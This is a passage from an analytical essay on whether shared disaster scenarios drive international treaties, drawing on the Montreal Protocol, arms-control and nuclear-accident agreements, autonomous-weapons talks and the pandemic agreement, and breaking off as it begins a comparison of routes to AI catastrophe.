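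The United States began to support international controls in 1983, when it asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban. In March 1985 twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. The United States and its allies also won a last-minute resolution allowing the UN Environment Programme to reopen negotiations, with 1987 as the target for a binding protocol. Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), which draws on Benedick's history of the talks, calls this resolution the springboard for Montreal.

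Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone levels in early spring over their station at Halley Bay were about 40% lower than in the 1960s.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland propose that CFCs destroy ozone |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosol sprays |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention, with a 1987 target for a binding protocol |
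| May 1985 | Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin report the Antarctic hole |
| November 1985 | *The New York Times* prints a satellite map of the hole |
| December 1986 | Formal negotiations on the protocol begin |
| September 1987 | 24 countries sign the Montreal Protocol |
| March 1988 | An international panel confirms that CFCs and related chemicals caused the hole |
| January 1989 | The Protocol enters into force |
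| June 1990 | Governments meeting in London agree to phase CFCs out completely |

The formal negotiations took only nine months, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). But the agreement came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and the hole was public knowledge for just over two of those years.

### Whether the negotiators ignored the hole

Benedick maintains that the negotiators set the ozone hole aside. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), he told a Senate committee that most scientists at the time considered it an anomaly, because models of ozone loss had not predicted it and it might have had a natural cause. Delegates argued instead from forecasts of average global ozone loss. Grevsmühl and Briday (2023), in *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy*, explain that if the case for controls had rested on Antarctica,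 contradictory findings from there could have endangered the whole negotiation.

Benedick had a reason to prefer this version, which makes the treaty look more far-sighted. In his testimony, he used the ozone story to argue that governments should act on environmental dangers before they have proof.

The political scientist Karen Litfin took a different view in *Ozone Discourses* (1994; reviewed by Parson, 1997, in *International Environmental Negotiations*). She argued that the hole was crucial, even though negotiators claimed not to be considering it, because it affected which interpretations of the science they found acceptable. Before the discovery, for example, a government could treat gaps in the models as a reason to wait, but afterwards the same gaps suggested that the models might be missing something much worse.

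Edward Parson's history of the negotiations, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), supports Benedick's account of the formal talks. In a passage that Grevsmühl and Briday quote, Parson finds all the records consistent with the claim that "negotiators did not consider the Antarctic ozone hole". The terms of the treaty fit this claim too. One argument for a 50% cut was that, on the evidence then available, it would minimize ozone loss. But the models had failed to predict the hole, so they gave delegates no reason to think a 50% cut would close it.

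Official records can't show what delegates were thinking, though. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who chaired the international ozone assessment, showed pictures of the hole at the start of the Montreal meeting. One delegate compared this to a trial in which the judge strikes a remark from the record after the jury has heard it. Watson also said in an interview that the satellite maps had made an impression on negotiators, especially those from the European Community. The cause of the hole was also becoming clearer. In July 1987, seven weeks before the signing, an American team reported in *Nature* that there was "little doubt" that chlorine was involved.

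Benedick and Litfin could therefore both be right, because delegates may have kept the hole out of their arguments without being able to forget it. Whether any government changed its position because of the hole matters more for the claim. Parson points out that Litfin's method does not allow her to test rival explanations, as she acknowledges. A rough test is to check which governments changed their positions between the discovery and the signing.

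Britain hardly changed its position, although its own scientists had found the hole. According to Benedick, the British government stopped funding their Antarctic work in 1985, and an association of American chemical manufacturers paid for it instead. The European Community still wanted only to freeze CFC use when the talks began, and the 50% cut was a compromise between a freeze and the 95% cut the United States proposed. The pictures may have made the Europeans more willing to compromise, but a delegate's recollection that they were memorable is weak evidence for that.

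The United States changed its position the most. In 1983 it was asking other countries for an aerosol ban that it already had, and by 1987 it wanted to eliminate CFCs almost entirely. The discovery of the hole between those dates could have contributed, but so could the 1986 assessment by about 150 scientists, which concluded that continued growth in CFC use would cause large ozone losses. Litfin herself calls the new attention to long-term growth that year a crucial change. Morris (2021) writes in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* that a legal petition had also compelled the EPA to draw up a plan to protect the ozone layer before the science was certain. Parson's history attributes the treaty's ambition mostly to a group of activist American officials, who took an extreme position and held it through months of opposition at home and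 abroad.

On this evidence, Benedick's account of the negotiations is better supported than Litfin's. Litfin is probably right that the ozone hole made resistance more awkward, but nobody has shown that it changed any government's vote.

### Why a hole in a shield was easy to picture

The ozone hole was unusually good at reaching the public, whatever its effect on delegates. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, Ungar (2000) argues that people came to understand something about ozone, while learning so little about climate change, because the ozone threat fitted "bridging metaphors", ideas from popular culture that let people grasp a scientific problem without learning the science. People who had seen a spaceship lose its shields in a film could understand why a hole in the ozone layer was dangerous. The threat also created what Ungar calls a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate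 and concrete danger with some relevance to everyday life.

Some ozone always remains in the ozone "hole". Farman and his colleagues had published a simple graph of declining ozone, which attracted little attention. NASA's scientists turned 140,000 satellite measurements a day into maps with only a few colours, which made a gradual thinning appear to have an edge. They then animated the maps so viewers could watch the hole form. American and European television broadcast the animations in colour at a time when most large newspapers still printed in black and white.

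People remembered the metaphor of a hole more easily than they applied it correctly. Meira Cartea (2016), in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, reports that eight in ten Spaniards wrongly thought the hole was the main physical cause of climate change. In September 1987 Debora MacKenzie complained in *New Scientist* that a television documentary had concentrated on Antarctica and its penguins, although scientists understood much better how CFCs depleted ozone over the rest of the world. She thought there was already enough evidence for an ambitious treaty without the hole.

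Hardly anyone lives under the Antarctic hole, so the public also needed a reason to feel personally at risk, and skin cancer gave them one. The EPA predicted that ozone loss would cause 40 million more cases in the United States over 88 years and 800,000 more deaths, according to the Church Times. People already associated the disease with sunbathing, and they could protect themselves to some extent by giving up spray cans. This fits the fear-appeal research, in which messages worked better when they stressed personal risk and offered an effective response.

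Skin cancer also affected the politics in Washington. Late in the negotiations, opponents of controls inside the Reagan administration suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. Newspapers mocked this as the "Ray-Ban plan", and Benedick says the backlash led to Reagan's personal decision to support strong controls. Reagan had recently had a cancerous growth removed, and Talk With Rattan's *Richard Benedick, Negotiator of Landmark Ozone Treaty, Dies at 88* (2024) mentions this as one suggested reason for his decision, though it is only a plausible guess about his motives.

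Neither the fear of skin cancer nor the phrase "protective shield" depended on the hole, since scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer before Molina and Rowland's paper and the phrase fits a layer that is thinning everywhere just as well. Grevsmühl and Briday argue that pictures of the hole mattered, but they found only a handful in circulation before the signing and describe press coverage as relatively weak even in the United States. Coverage was weaker still in the European Community, whose governments most needed persuading.

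### What the treaty was worth to the United States

Economists have a simpler explanation for American support, which is that the treaty was worth much more to the United States than it cost. Sunstein reproduces EPA estimates from Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft* that compare the Protocol with the same controls in the United States alone. Monetary values are in billions of 1985 dollars.

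| | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | $1,373 | $3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | $21 | $21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Cutting its own CFCs would have brought the United States benefits about 65 times the costs even if no other country had made cuts, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation multiplied those benefits by 2.6 at no extra cost. It also made the protection last, because growth in CFCs elsewhere would otherwise have cancelled almost all the effect of American cuts by 2100.

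Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The EPA expected more than five million such deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if countries halved their CFC use. Many of those deaths lay far in the future, so the value of preventing them depends heavily on the discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down later benefits. A dollar of benefit in a hundred years is worth about 14 cents today at 2% a year, but less than one cent at 5%. The analysis used a relatively low rate, and a higher one would reduce the 65-to-1 ratio. But in a 1997 Canadian study that counted effects only up to 2060, the estimated worldwide benefits still exceeded the costs by roughly $900 billion.

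Sunstein argues that cost-benefit calculations largely determined American policy. In 1987 the White House budget office was resisting strong controls while the EPA supported them. The president's Council of Economic Advisers then found that the benefits of preventing deaths far exceeded the costs, which Benedick called "a major break". Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, objects that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive. He argues that a coalition of scientists and officials won despite Reagan's long resistance, with help from American companies that wanted their European competitors to face the same rules.

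Grundmann's account of where the policy came from is more convincing, because the United States had supported international controls for about four years before the council's study. The study may still have saved the policy when opponents tried to weaken it. Grundmann's explanation for Europe's later change of position, the election of the German Greens to parliament, also has a timing problem, because the Greens first won seats in 1983 and the European Community kept resisting controls for years afterward.

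The EPA based its estimates on forecasts of gradual ozone loss worldwide, so the economic case for the treaty would have been just as strong if Farman and his colleagues had never reported the ozone hole.

### DuPont and the search for substitutes

DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, fought controls in the 1970s, when an executive told the Senate that the theory that CFCs deplete ozone was "purely speculative". In 1986 the company supported an international freeze. That September the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, also accepted international controls.

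Grevsmühl and Briday say that research on CFC replacements had advanced only slightly since 1977, and that even the biggest American companies opposed a binding treaty until the last months before Montreal. Benedick agrees that the treaty's targets were initially beyond the best available technology. This evidence complicates the popular explanation that DuPont already had substitutes to sell, which European officials suspected at the time. Companies could accept a freeze, which would protect their existing sales, while opposing deep cuts.

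DuPont had less to lose than ICI. The aerosol ban had already taken away much of its American market, and CFCs were not especially profitable. It also had a good chance of leading the market for replacements, but few customers would pay more for them while they could still buy CFCs. A treaty would solve this by guaranteeing demand everywhere. Once governments had signed, companies found replacements sooner and more cheaply than anyone had predicted. For example, AT&T helped develop a solvent from citrus fruit for cleaning circuit boards.

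The discovery of the ozone hole may have encouraged DuPont to change its position, since the company called a freeze a justified precaution. But Sunstein considers DuPont's reasons unclear and gives at least as much weight to public relations and commercial advantage.

### Trade restrictions and payments

DuPont warned that if only some countries signed, production would move to the others. The Protocol addressed this by restricting trade in CFCs between members and non-members. A country loses little by staying out of such a treaty while it has few members, but it loses its suppliers and export markets once most of the major producers and buyers have joined. As in an assurance game, the restrictions gave each country a reason to join if it expected others to join, whatever it thought about the danger.

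Poorer countries had less to gain from the protocol. China and India pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced more than 90% of its CFCs. An Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, so the harm that moved American voters was much less frightening in most of Asia and Africa. Ozone loss therefore threatened countries very unequally, although a canonical scenario is supposed to threaten all parties.

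The negotiators compensated for the difference by giving developing countries easier terms. These countries could increase their CFC use up to a limit for ten years and then had another ten to halve it. Governments also set up a fund to help developing countries pay for new technology. Sunstein says it started with $400 million, though his figure is second-hand. Developing countries didn't have to share the American view of the disaster to join, as long as joining was affordable and staying out was too expensive.

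### What changed once scientists knew the cause

While delegates in Montreal were finishing the text, an expedition in Antarctica was flying instruments through the ozone hole in a converted spy plane. About two weeks after the signing, the expedition reported high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, confirmed that CFCs and halons, related chemicals containing bromine, were responsible. It also found that ozone had declined slightly between 1969 and 1986 over North America, Europe, China and other populated regions. The panel's report appeared six months after the protocol was signed, although Sunstein lists it among the findings that helped lead to the agreement.

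The new findings undermined the treaty that governments had just signed. The models behind it had predicted neither the hole nor the ozone losses elsewhere, so they were probably underestimating the danger. Scientists also now knew roughly how much chlorine was dangerous, because chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 without visible effect before the ozone collapsed. By 1988 chlorine in the atmosphere had reached 3 parts per billion, and stabilising it at that level would have made the hole permanent.

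Halving CFC production could not bring chlorine back down to 2 parts per billion. Some CFCs last for a century or more, so even the reduced emissions would have kept accumulating. According to Parson, negotiators in the talks after 1987 began to compare proposals by their effect on chlorine. In effect, they now had a threshold and a way to measure their distance from it. The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments needed both in order to cooperate.

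The European Community now changed sides and pressed for a complete phase-out. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end the use of CFCs, halons and the solvent carbon tetrachloride in industrialised countries by 2000. Self-interest helped again, because ICI had come to see substitutes as a commercial opportunity. In Copenhagen in 1992, Watson told delegates that ozone loss was "significantly more serious" than when they last met. India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* describes how the evidence alarmed delegates into bringing the deadlines forward. The list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from 8 to more than 90.

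The 1987 treaty made it easy to act on such evidence. It required scientific assessments, the first of which were complete by July 1989 (Watson 1991, in *Ozone Depletion*). Parson also cites Patrick Szell, who studied the ozone negotiations and observed that supporters of strong controls used periods of high public concern to pass measures that opponents could not reverse when the concern faded. An alarming discovery could therefore have a lasting effect even if the public soon lost interest, provided a treaty was already in place to amend.

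The ozone hole was discovered too late to start the negotiations, and it probably influenced the 1987 text only modestly. It did much more to strengthen the treaty afterwards, once scientists had linked it to CFCs and had also found ozone losses over populated countries. Without the hole, governments would probably still have agreed to some limits on CFCs in 1987, because the deadline, the American demands and the economic case did not depend on it. But they would have had much less reason to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out in 1990.

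## Agreements without a scenario, and scenarios without an agreement

Nuclear winter and the ozone hole come up often in this debate partly because treaties followed both. A fairer test must also include agreements that states reached with no disaster in mind, and disasters that everyone could picture but that led to no agreement.

### Sorting the cases

Few dangers have had a full, agreed scenario, so a looser standard is more practical. A case counts as vivid if both the public and the officials involved knew of a real event or a well-known picture of disaster before the talks ended. An agreement counts as binding if it is in force and places specific legal duties on states, rather than letting each state set its own.

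| | Binding agreement | Weak agreement or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Vivid scenario or warning shot** | Nuclear test ban (1963); nuclear accident conventions (1986) | Three Mile Island (1979); Fukushima (2011); autonomous weapons after *Slaughterbots* (2017); climate change |
| **Little or none** | Antarctic Treaty (1959); Biological Weapons Convention (1972); ban on blinding lasers (1995) | Ban on producing nuclear material for weapons |

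COVID-19 falls between the two upper cells, because governments have adopted a treaty that nobody can sign yet.

The lower right cell, for dangers with neither a shared scenario nor a treaty, is the hardest to fill because few people write about such cases. One example is the proposed ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The UN General Assembly asked for it in 1993, and three decades later the negotiating body in Geneva still had no text. Frontier AI would belong in the same cell, but it can't count as evidence here because it is the case we are trying to explain.

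### Agreements that no disaster prompted

In December 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent, and lets the parties inspect each other's stations at any time. Seven of the twelve claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped, so the treaty set the disputes aside. Governments worried that the Cold War would spread south, but nobody was campaigning to prevent an Antarctic catastrophe. Scientists from the same twelve countries had just spent eighteen months working there on a joint research programme, and their governments wanted that cooperation to continue.

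The Antarctic Treaty shows that bitter rivals can accept inspections without agreeing on a catastrophe scenario. But neither superpower had to give up anything it was using, so someone who believes coordination requires an agreed scenario could fairly argue that Antarctica is a poor comparison for frontier AI.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a better test because it bans a whole class of weapons that both superpowers had developed. Russell (2022), a computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, traces it to a 1966 letter in which American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread weapons of mass extermination. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that such weapons would make the United States less secure, and renounced them in 1969 without waiting for a Soviet promise. Britain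 then helped start the negotiations that led to the treaty.

The scientists' warning was a scenario of a kind, but it had no name or image that the public knew. It also appealed to self-interest more than most disaster stories do, since a country with nuclear weapons has a lot to lose if poorer countries can afford something nearly as deadly. People could picture one incident from March 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, a chemical weapon. The scandal turned opinion against both chemical and biological weapons, so someone could reasonably move this case up a row.

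The convention's effect is less clear. It has no inspections, and Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* that it failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme, which defectors eventually exposed. The United States had given up its weapons before the treaty and the Soviet Union carried on afterwards, so this is a poor example of cooperation by Keohane's standard, which requires governments to adjust their policies to each other. The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017), argues that the ban worked anyway because it created such a powerful stigma that there have been almost no bioterror attacks and nearly all biotechnology funding is civilian. The stigma is probably real, but terrorists also have practical reasons to avoid weapons that are hard to make and control.

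Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle. According to a 1998 Red Cross statement, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, this was the first such ban since 1868, when states outlawed exploding bullets. The ban is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. The convention's first review conference adopted the ban on 13 October 1995 (Doswald-Beck 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*).

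It is debatable whether this case had a vivid image. According to Ratnasabapathy's *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (1995), the Red Cross campaign told the story of an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who was looking through a rangefinder when a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded him. Blindness is easy to imagine and fear, but the weapons would have injured soldiers one at a time, and nobody suggested they threatened whole countries.

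The United States switched from opposing a ban to supporting one shortly before the conference. Human Rights Watch had described it as one of the main opponents, with several laser programmes under way and military lawyers who considered deliberate blinding legal. The Pentagon then gave up lasers designed to blind people permanently but kept those it used to measure distances, guide weapons and disable sensors. The treaty makes nearly the same distinction, so the American military lost very little by it.

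The same conference agreed to ban blinding lasers but failed to agree on landmines, a far more visible problem. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that most countries had come mainly to tighten the rules on mines because of their horrendous effects on civilians. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, nearly 70 campaigning groups followed the meeting, and campaigners ran international media campaigns against mines. However, armies already relied on mines but not on blinding lasers. Campaigners got a mine ban two years later, but only through separate negotiations, and the United States, Russia and China did not join.

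### Two treaties that followed a shock

The 1963 test ban followed two quite different shocks. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected. The fallout, or radioactive dust, sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Scientists later found radioactive strontium in milk and in children's teeth, which gave even parents thousands of miles from a test site a reason to worry. In October 1962 the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline, and that August they and Britain signed the test ban.

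The treaty came nine years after the Pacific test but only ten months after the crisis, so the crisis seems to have made it urgent. The fallout better explains what the treaty covers, which is tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Countries could still test underground, where the radiation mostly stays. Leaving out underground tests also got around a long dispute over inspections, because governments could detect tests above ground from a distance. The treaty largely solved the problem of fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before.

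Governments moved much faster after Chernobyl. On 28 April 1986 workers at a Swedish nuclear plant noticed abnormal radiation, which came from a Soviet reactor that had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government had not warned neighbouring countries. By 26 September governments had adopted two conventions. One requires a country to tell others promptly about a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries can request and provide emergency help.

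This was possible because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could convene both sides of the Cold War and had experts whom both trusted. It had also published voluntary guidelines on the two subjects in 1984 and 1985, which gave the drafters a starting point. Chernobyl is a good example, cited by Chatham House, of a crisis doing what foresight could not. But the conventions covered only sharing information and providing help, and neither made any reactor safer. A treaty on reactor safety came only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports.

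### A film about killer drones

Campaigners against autonomous weapons set out to give governments a picture of disaster. Once switched on, these weapons choose and attack targets without further human involvement. In 2015 Russell told a UN meeting in Geneva that a shipping container might one day hold a million tiny armed drones, each able to kill a person at close range. He meant to appeal to national self-interest, since cheap weapons of mass destruction would endanger everyone. Russell recalls that the Cuban, Pakistani and Venezuelan ambassadors warmed to him after the speech, while the American and British delegations did not.

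The press kept illustrating autonomous weapons with pictures of the Terminator, which made them look like fantasy. So in 2017 Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which an arms company's chief executive demonstrates a miniature drone, and swarms of these drones then attack the US Congress and university students. He presented it at an event during the UN talks that November. By 2021 it had more than 70 million views, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021). The institute paid for the film and had an interest in reporting a large number, but the film clearly reached a lot of people. Russell says stills from it gradually began to replace the Terminator pictures.

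The film did less well with officials. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. Amandeep Gill, the Indian diplomat who chaired the talks, said that "the robots are not taking over the world", Digital Trends reported. Some independent experts were unconvinced too. In an article excerpted by the security think tank CNAS (2017), the analyst Paul Scharre wrote that the film's slick production helped hide its "leaps of logic".

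Nine years later there was still no treaty. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate binding rules by 2028. But the conference worked by consensus, so any member could block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal weakened over the last two days. The phrase "consider and formulate" was added as an alternative to "negotiate", and the planned protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". By half past three on the last morning, the text no longer mentioned negotiations, prohibitions or restrictions. The delegates told an expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but they put off deciding whether it would be binding.

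The opponents had stopped arguing that the weapons were imaginary. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia considered existing law sufficient, while the United States preferred voluntary rules. By then a UN report had described drones in Libya hunting down retreating fighters in 2020. Russia's stated reason had changed since 2017 but its opposition had not, which suggests that a more believable scenario would have made little difference to its position.

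*Slaughterbots* never became a canonical scenario because the major military powers did not accept it, and someone who holds the strong claim could cite this in reply. But those powers also had the most to lose from a ban, which gave them a reason to reject the scenario. The film may have helped to win over other governments. Russell counted 30 countries in favour of a ban in 2022, and campaigners in 2026 counted 98 that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The second category is looser, so the real increase is less than 68, and nobody has shown how much of it came from the film.

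### Accidents and a warming climate

When a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down on 28 March 1979, a disaster scenario was already in cinemas. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a fictional nuclear accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier. About 140,000 people left the area, although very little radiation escaped. The United States overhauled its safety rules, and American operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. Other governments studied the lessons, but none of them had suffered any harm that a treaty could have prevented. After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied the American inspection body.

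In March 2011 television viewers watched explosions at the Fukushima nuclear plant, and the accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl. Yet governments agreed only to a voluntary action plan, and in 2015 they turned down a Swiss proposal to write stricter design requirements into the 1994 nuclear safety treaty. Most of the escaped radiation had blown out over the Pacific. Countries were also already required to notify each other of accidents, so the easiest things to agree on were in place before Fukushima.

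Climate change is a less clear example of an agreement without a scenario. It has many familiar images, such as melting ice and burning forests, but no single shared scenario. The Paris Agreement of 2015 is legally a treaty, but each country sets its own target for cutting emissions and faces no penalty for missing it, so the obligations are mostly to report and to submit new targets. Supporters of the claim could say that a single scenario would have produced a stronger agreement, but Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments point to two other reasons for the weakness, an uncertain threshold and the cost of restraint, and a clearer scenario would not remove them.

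### COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

Nearly every government in the world had to deal with COVID-19 at the same time, which made it as widely shared as a scenario could be. In December 2021 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) began work on a treaty to prevent a repeat. They needed 13 formal rounds of talks, according to IISD, and finished a text in April 2025. In the committee vote that May, 124 countries were in favour, none were against and 11 abstained, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The assembly adopted the agreement the next day. The United States did not support it, and its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the assembly by video that "we're not going to participate in that", UN Geneva (2025) reported.

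The agreement is still not in force. Negotiators finished it by leaving out an annex on how countries will share dangerous pathogens and divide the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Governments can't sign the agreement until the assembly adopts this annex, and then 60 of them have to ratify the agreement. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex and extended the talks (WHO, *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly*, 2026). In November they promised to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

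The dispute is about who gets what. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes African governments insisting that access to pathogens and a share of the benefits must have equal weight, and rejecting a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". Their proposal would require manufacturers to sign a contract to share benefits before seeing the data. During COVID-19, rich countries had bought up most of the early vaccines. The negotiators all remember the same pandemic, but they drew different lessons from it about what a treaty should fix.

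In 2024 governments did amend the International Health Regulations, the existing binding rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. Revising these rules was easier than creating new ones. For the larger agreement, though, COVID-19 is strong evidence that a shared disaster is not enough.

### Policy windows and the five conditions

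In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why some crises change policy and others don't. He had studied how health and transport issues gained and lost attention in Washington, and thought three things had to coincide: people see a problem, experts have a workable proposal, and the political mood or the people in power favour action. This opens a "policy window", usually for a short time. "Policy entrepreneurs", who may have spent years promoting a proposal, then try to get it adopted before the window closes.

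In Kingdon's theory, a scenario or a warning shot can supply only the sense that there is a problem. The theory explains the speed of the 1986 conventions well, since the IAEA had its guidelines ready when Chernobyl exploded. But Kingdon was writing about one government. A treaty needs a policy window to open in several countries at about the same time, which must be much rarer.

Writers on AI policy have adapted the theory to international agreements. They propose that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an agreement if five conditions already hold: an established institution can bring governments together and draft a text, the cause of the harm is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests are close enough to overcome their rivalry, and a technical or legal remedy is available. The ratings below are rough judgments about the cases with a vivid danger.

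| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Political alignment | Available remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Voluntary reviews |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Slight | No | Partly | Voluntary plan |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Partly | Little so far | No | Yes | Further talks |
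| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Self-chosen targets |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed origin | Yes | No | Partly | Adopted but not in force |

The conditions fit the cases fairly well. The test ban and the Chernobyl conventions meet all or nearly all of them, and none of the other cases does. But most of the conditions, taken individually, do little to separate the successes from the disappointments. All five disappointing cases had an institution, three had a clear cause, and climate change and COVID-19 did enormous harm across borders.

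Political alignment is the only factor that separates the binding agreements from the rest in every case. The theory risks becoming circular here, because the easiest way to tell that governments' interests were aligned is that they reached an agreement. For some cases, evidence of governments' positions predates the outcome. American and Russian opposition to binding rules on autonomous weapons goes back years before the 2026 conference, and Kennedy and Khrushchev were writing to each other about a test ban within two months of the Cuban crisis. For Three Mile Island and Fukushima, it is harder to say whether governments opposed a treaty or saw no need for one.

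The five conditions apply to warning shots, so they are less relevant to the three agreements made without one. In those cases there was no harm to trace, and none had crossed a border. The states involved were willing, and the remedy only required them to refrain from something.

The binding agreements all required little of the countries that joined them. The superpowers had no military bases to close in Antarctica. Nixon had decided that biological weapons were not worth having, and the Pentagon had lost interest in weapons that blind permanently. The test ban still allowed underground testing, and the Chernobyl conventions required little more than notifying other countries of an accident. By contrast, cutting emissions means replacing most of the world's energy supply, and the major powers expect autonomous weapons to help them win wars.

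The size of the concession therefore explains the outcomes better than the vividness of the scenario, though not perfectly. A concession is easy to call small once a government has made it. The Soviet Union thought biological weapons valuable enough that it cheated to keep them. Some agreements also involved real sacrifices, such as the INF Treaty, under which the superpowers destroyed thousands of missiles.

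Negotiators can sometimes reduce what states must give up by narrowing a ban. Russell describes a meeting at which supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons discussed banning only the small ones, by setting a minimum weight and explosive charge. Major powers could have kept their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft, but swarms of tiny drones would have been illegal. The 1868 ban on exploding bullets was similar, covering only projectiles under 400 grams. Russell would prefer a narrow ban to none, but he fears that manufacturers would keep pushing against the limit and that people would come to accept machines deciding whom to kill.

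The countries that lead in frontier AI would give up a lot by restraining it, so the laser ban and the Antarctic Treaty are weak precedents for a treaty limiting its development. They are better precedents for a promise not to build something that no country much wants. An agreement to report serious AI accidents to other governments would resemble the 1986 conventions, and governments might accept it for the same reason.

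Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presented the laser ban as a model for outlawing autonomous weapons. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, objected that the comparison overlooked crucial differences between the two weapons. The 2026 conference supports this objection, because it operated under the same convention and consensus rule, with a much more famous campaign, and still could not ban weapons that armies wanted.

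### How much ten cases can prove

Leaving out COVID-19, states reached binding agreements in two of the six cases with a vivid scenario or warning shot, and in three of the four without one. This difference more plausibly comes from which cases people remember than from vivid dangers making agreement less likely. People remember disasters whether or not a treaty follows, but they remember less dramatic problems mainly when a treaty makes them notable. A complete list would probably add dozens of forgotten failures to the lower right cell, and cases without a scenario would no longer show a higher rate of agreement.

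The result also depends on what counts as vivid. Suppose we count the dangers behind the laser ban and the Biological Weapons Convention as vivid, because of the soldier blinded in the Gulf War and the dead sheep in Utah. Then states agreed in half the cases with a vivid danger (four of eight) and half of those without one (one of two). Because reclassifying two cases changes the result so much, we can't use it to judge whether scenarios help.

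The cases are not independent either. Three concern nuclear power plants, and the response to each accident shaped the response to the next. The laser ban and the talks on autonomous weapons both came under the same convention, and the ban encouraged campaigners to pursue the talks.

These problems matter less for the claims that a scenario is necessary or sufficient, because one clear exception would refute either claim. COVID-19 and autonomous weapons are good evidence that a vivid danger is not enough. The evidence that a scenario is unnecessary is less decisive. Rivals did make binding commitments without a shared picture of disaster, but in the best example, the Biological Weapons Convention, one of the two main rivals broke its commitment. One could still argue that states need such a picture before they will give up something they value and keep their word.

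Two of the placements could also change soon. The pandemic annex is due in May 2027, and the expert group on autonomous weapons has until the end of 2028 to produce a text.

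## AI's many routes to catastrophe

In most of these cases, negotiators argued about costs but knew which danger they were discussing. An official warned about AI, by contrast, might think of an engineered plague, a nuclear war, machines that escape control or a slow breakdown of institutions. These dangers would harm different people and call for limits on different activities. It helps to see what an agreement on each danger would have to contain before asking whether this variety weakens governments' will to act.

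### Six routes compared

The table covers six routes that writers on AI risk often discuss. The entries are rough judgments, and a real disaster could combine several routes.

| Route | Who suffers | Who would have to hold back | What an agreement would limit | Can anyone state a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
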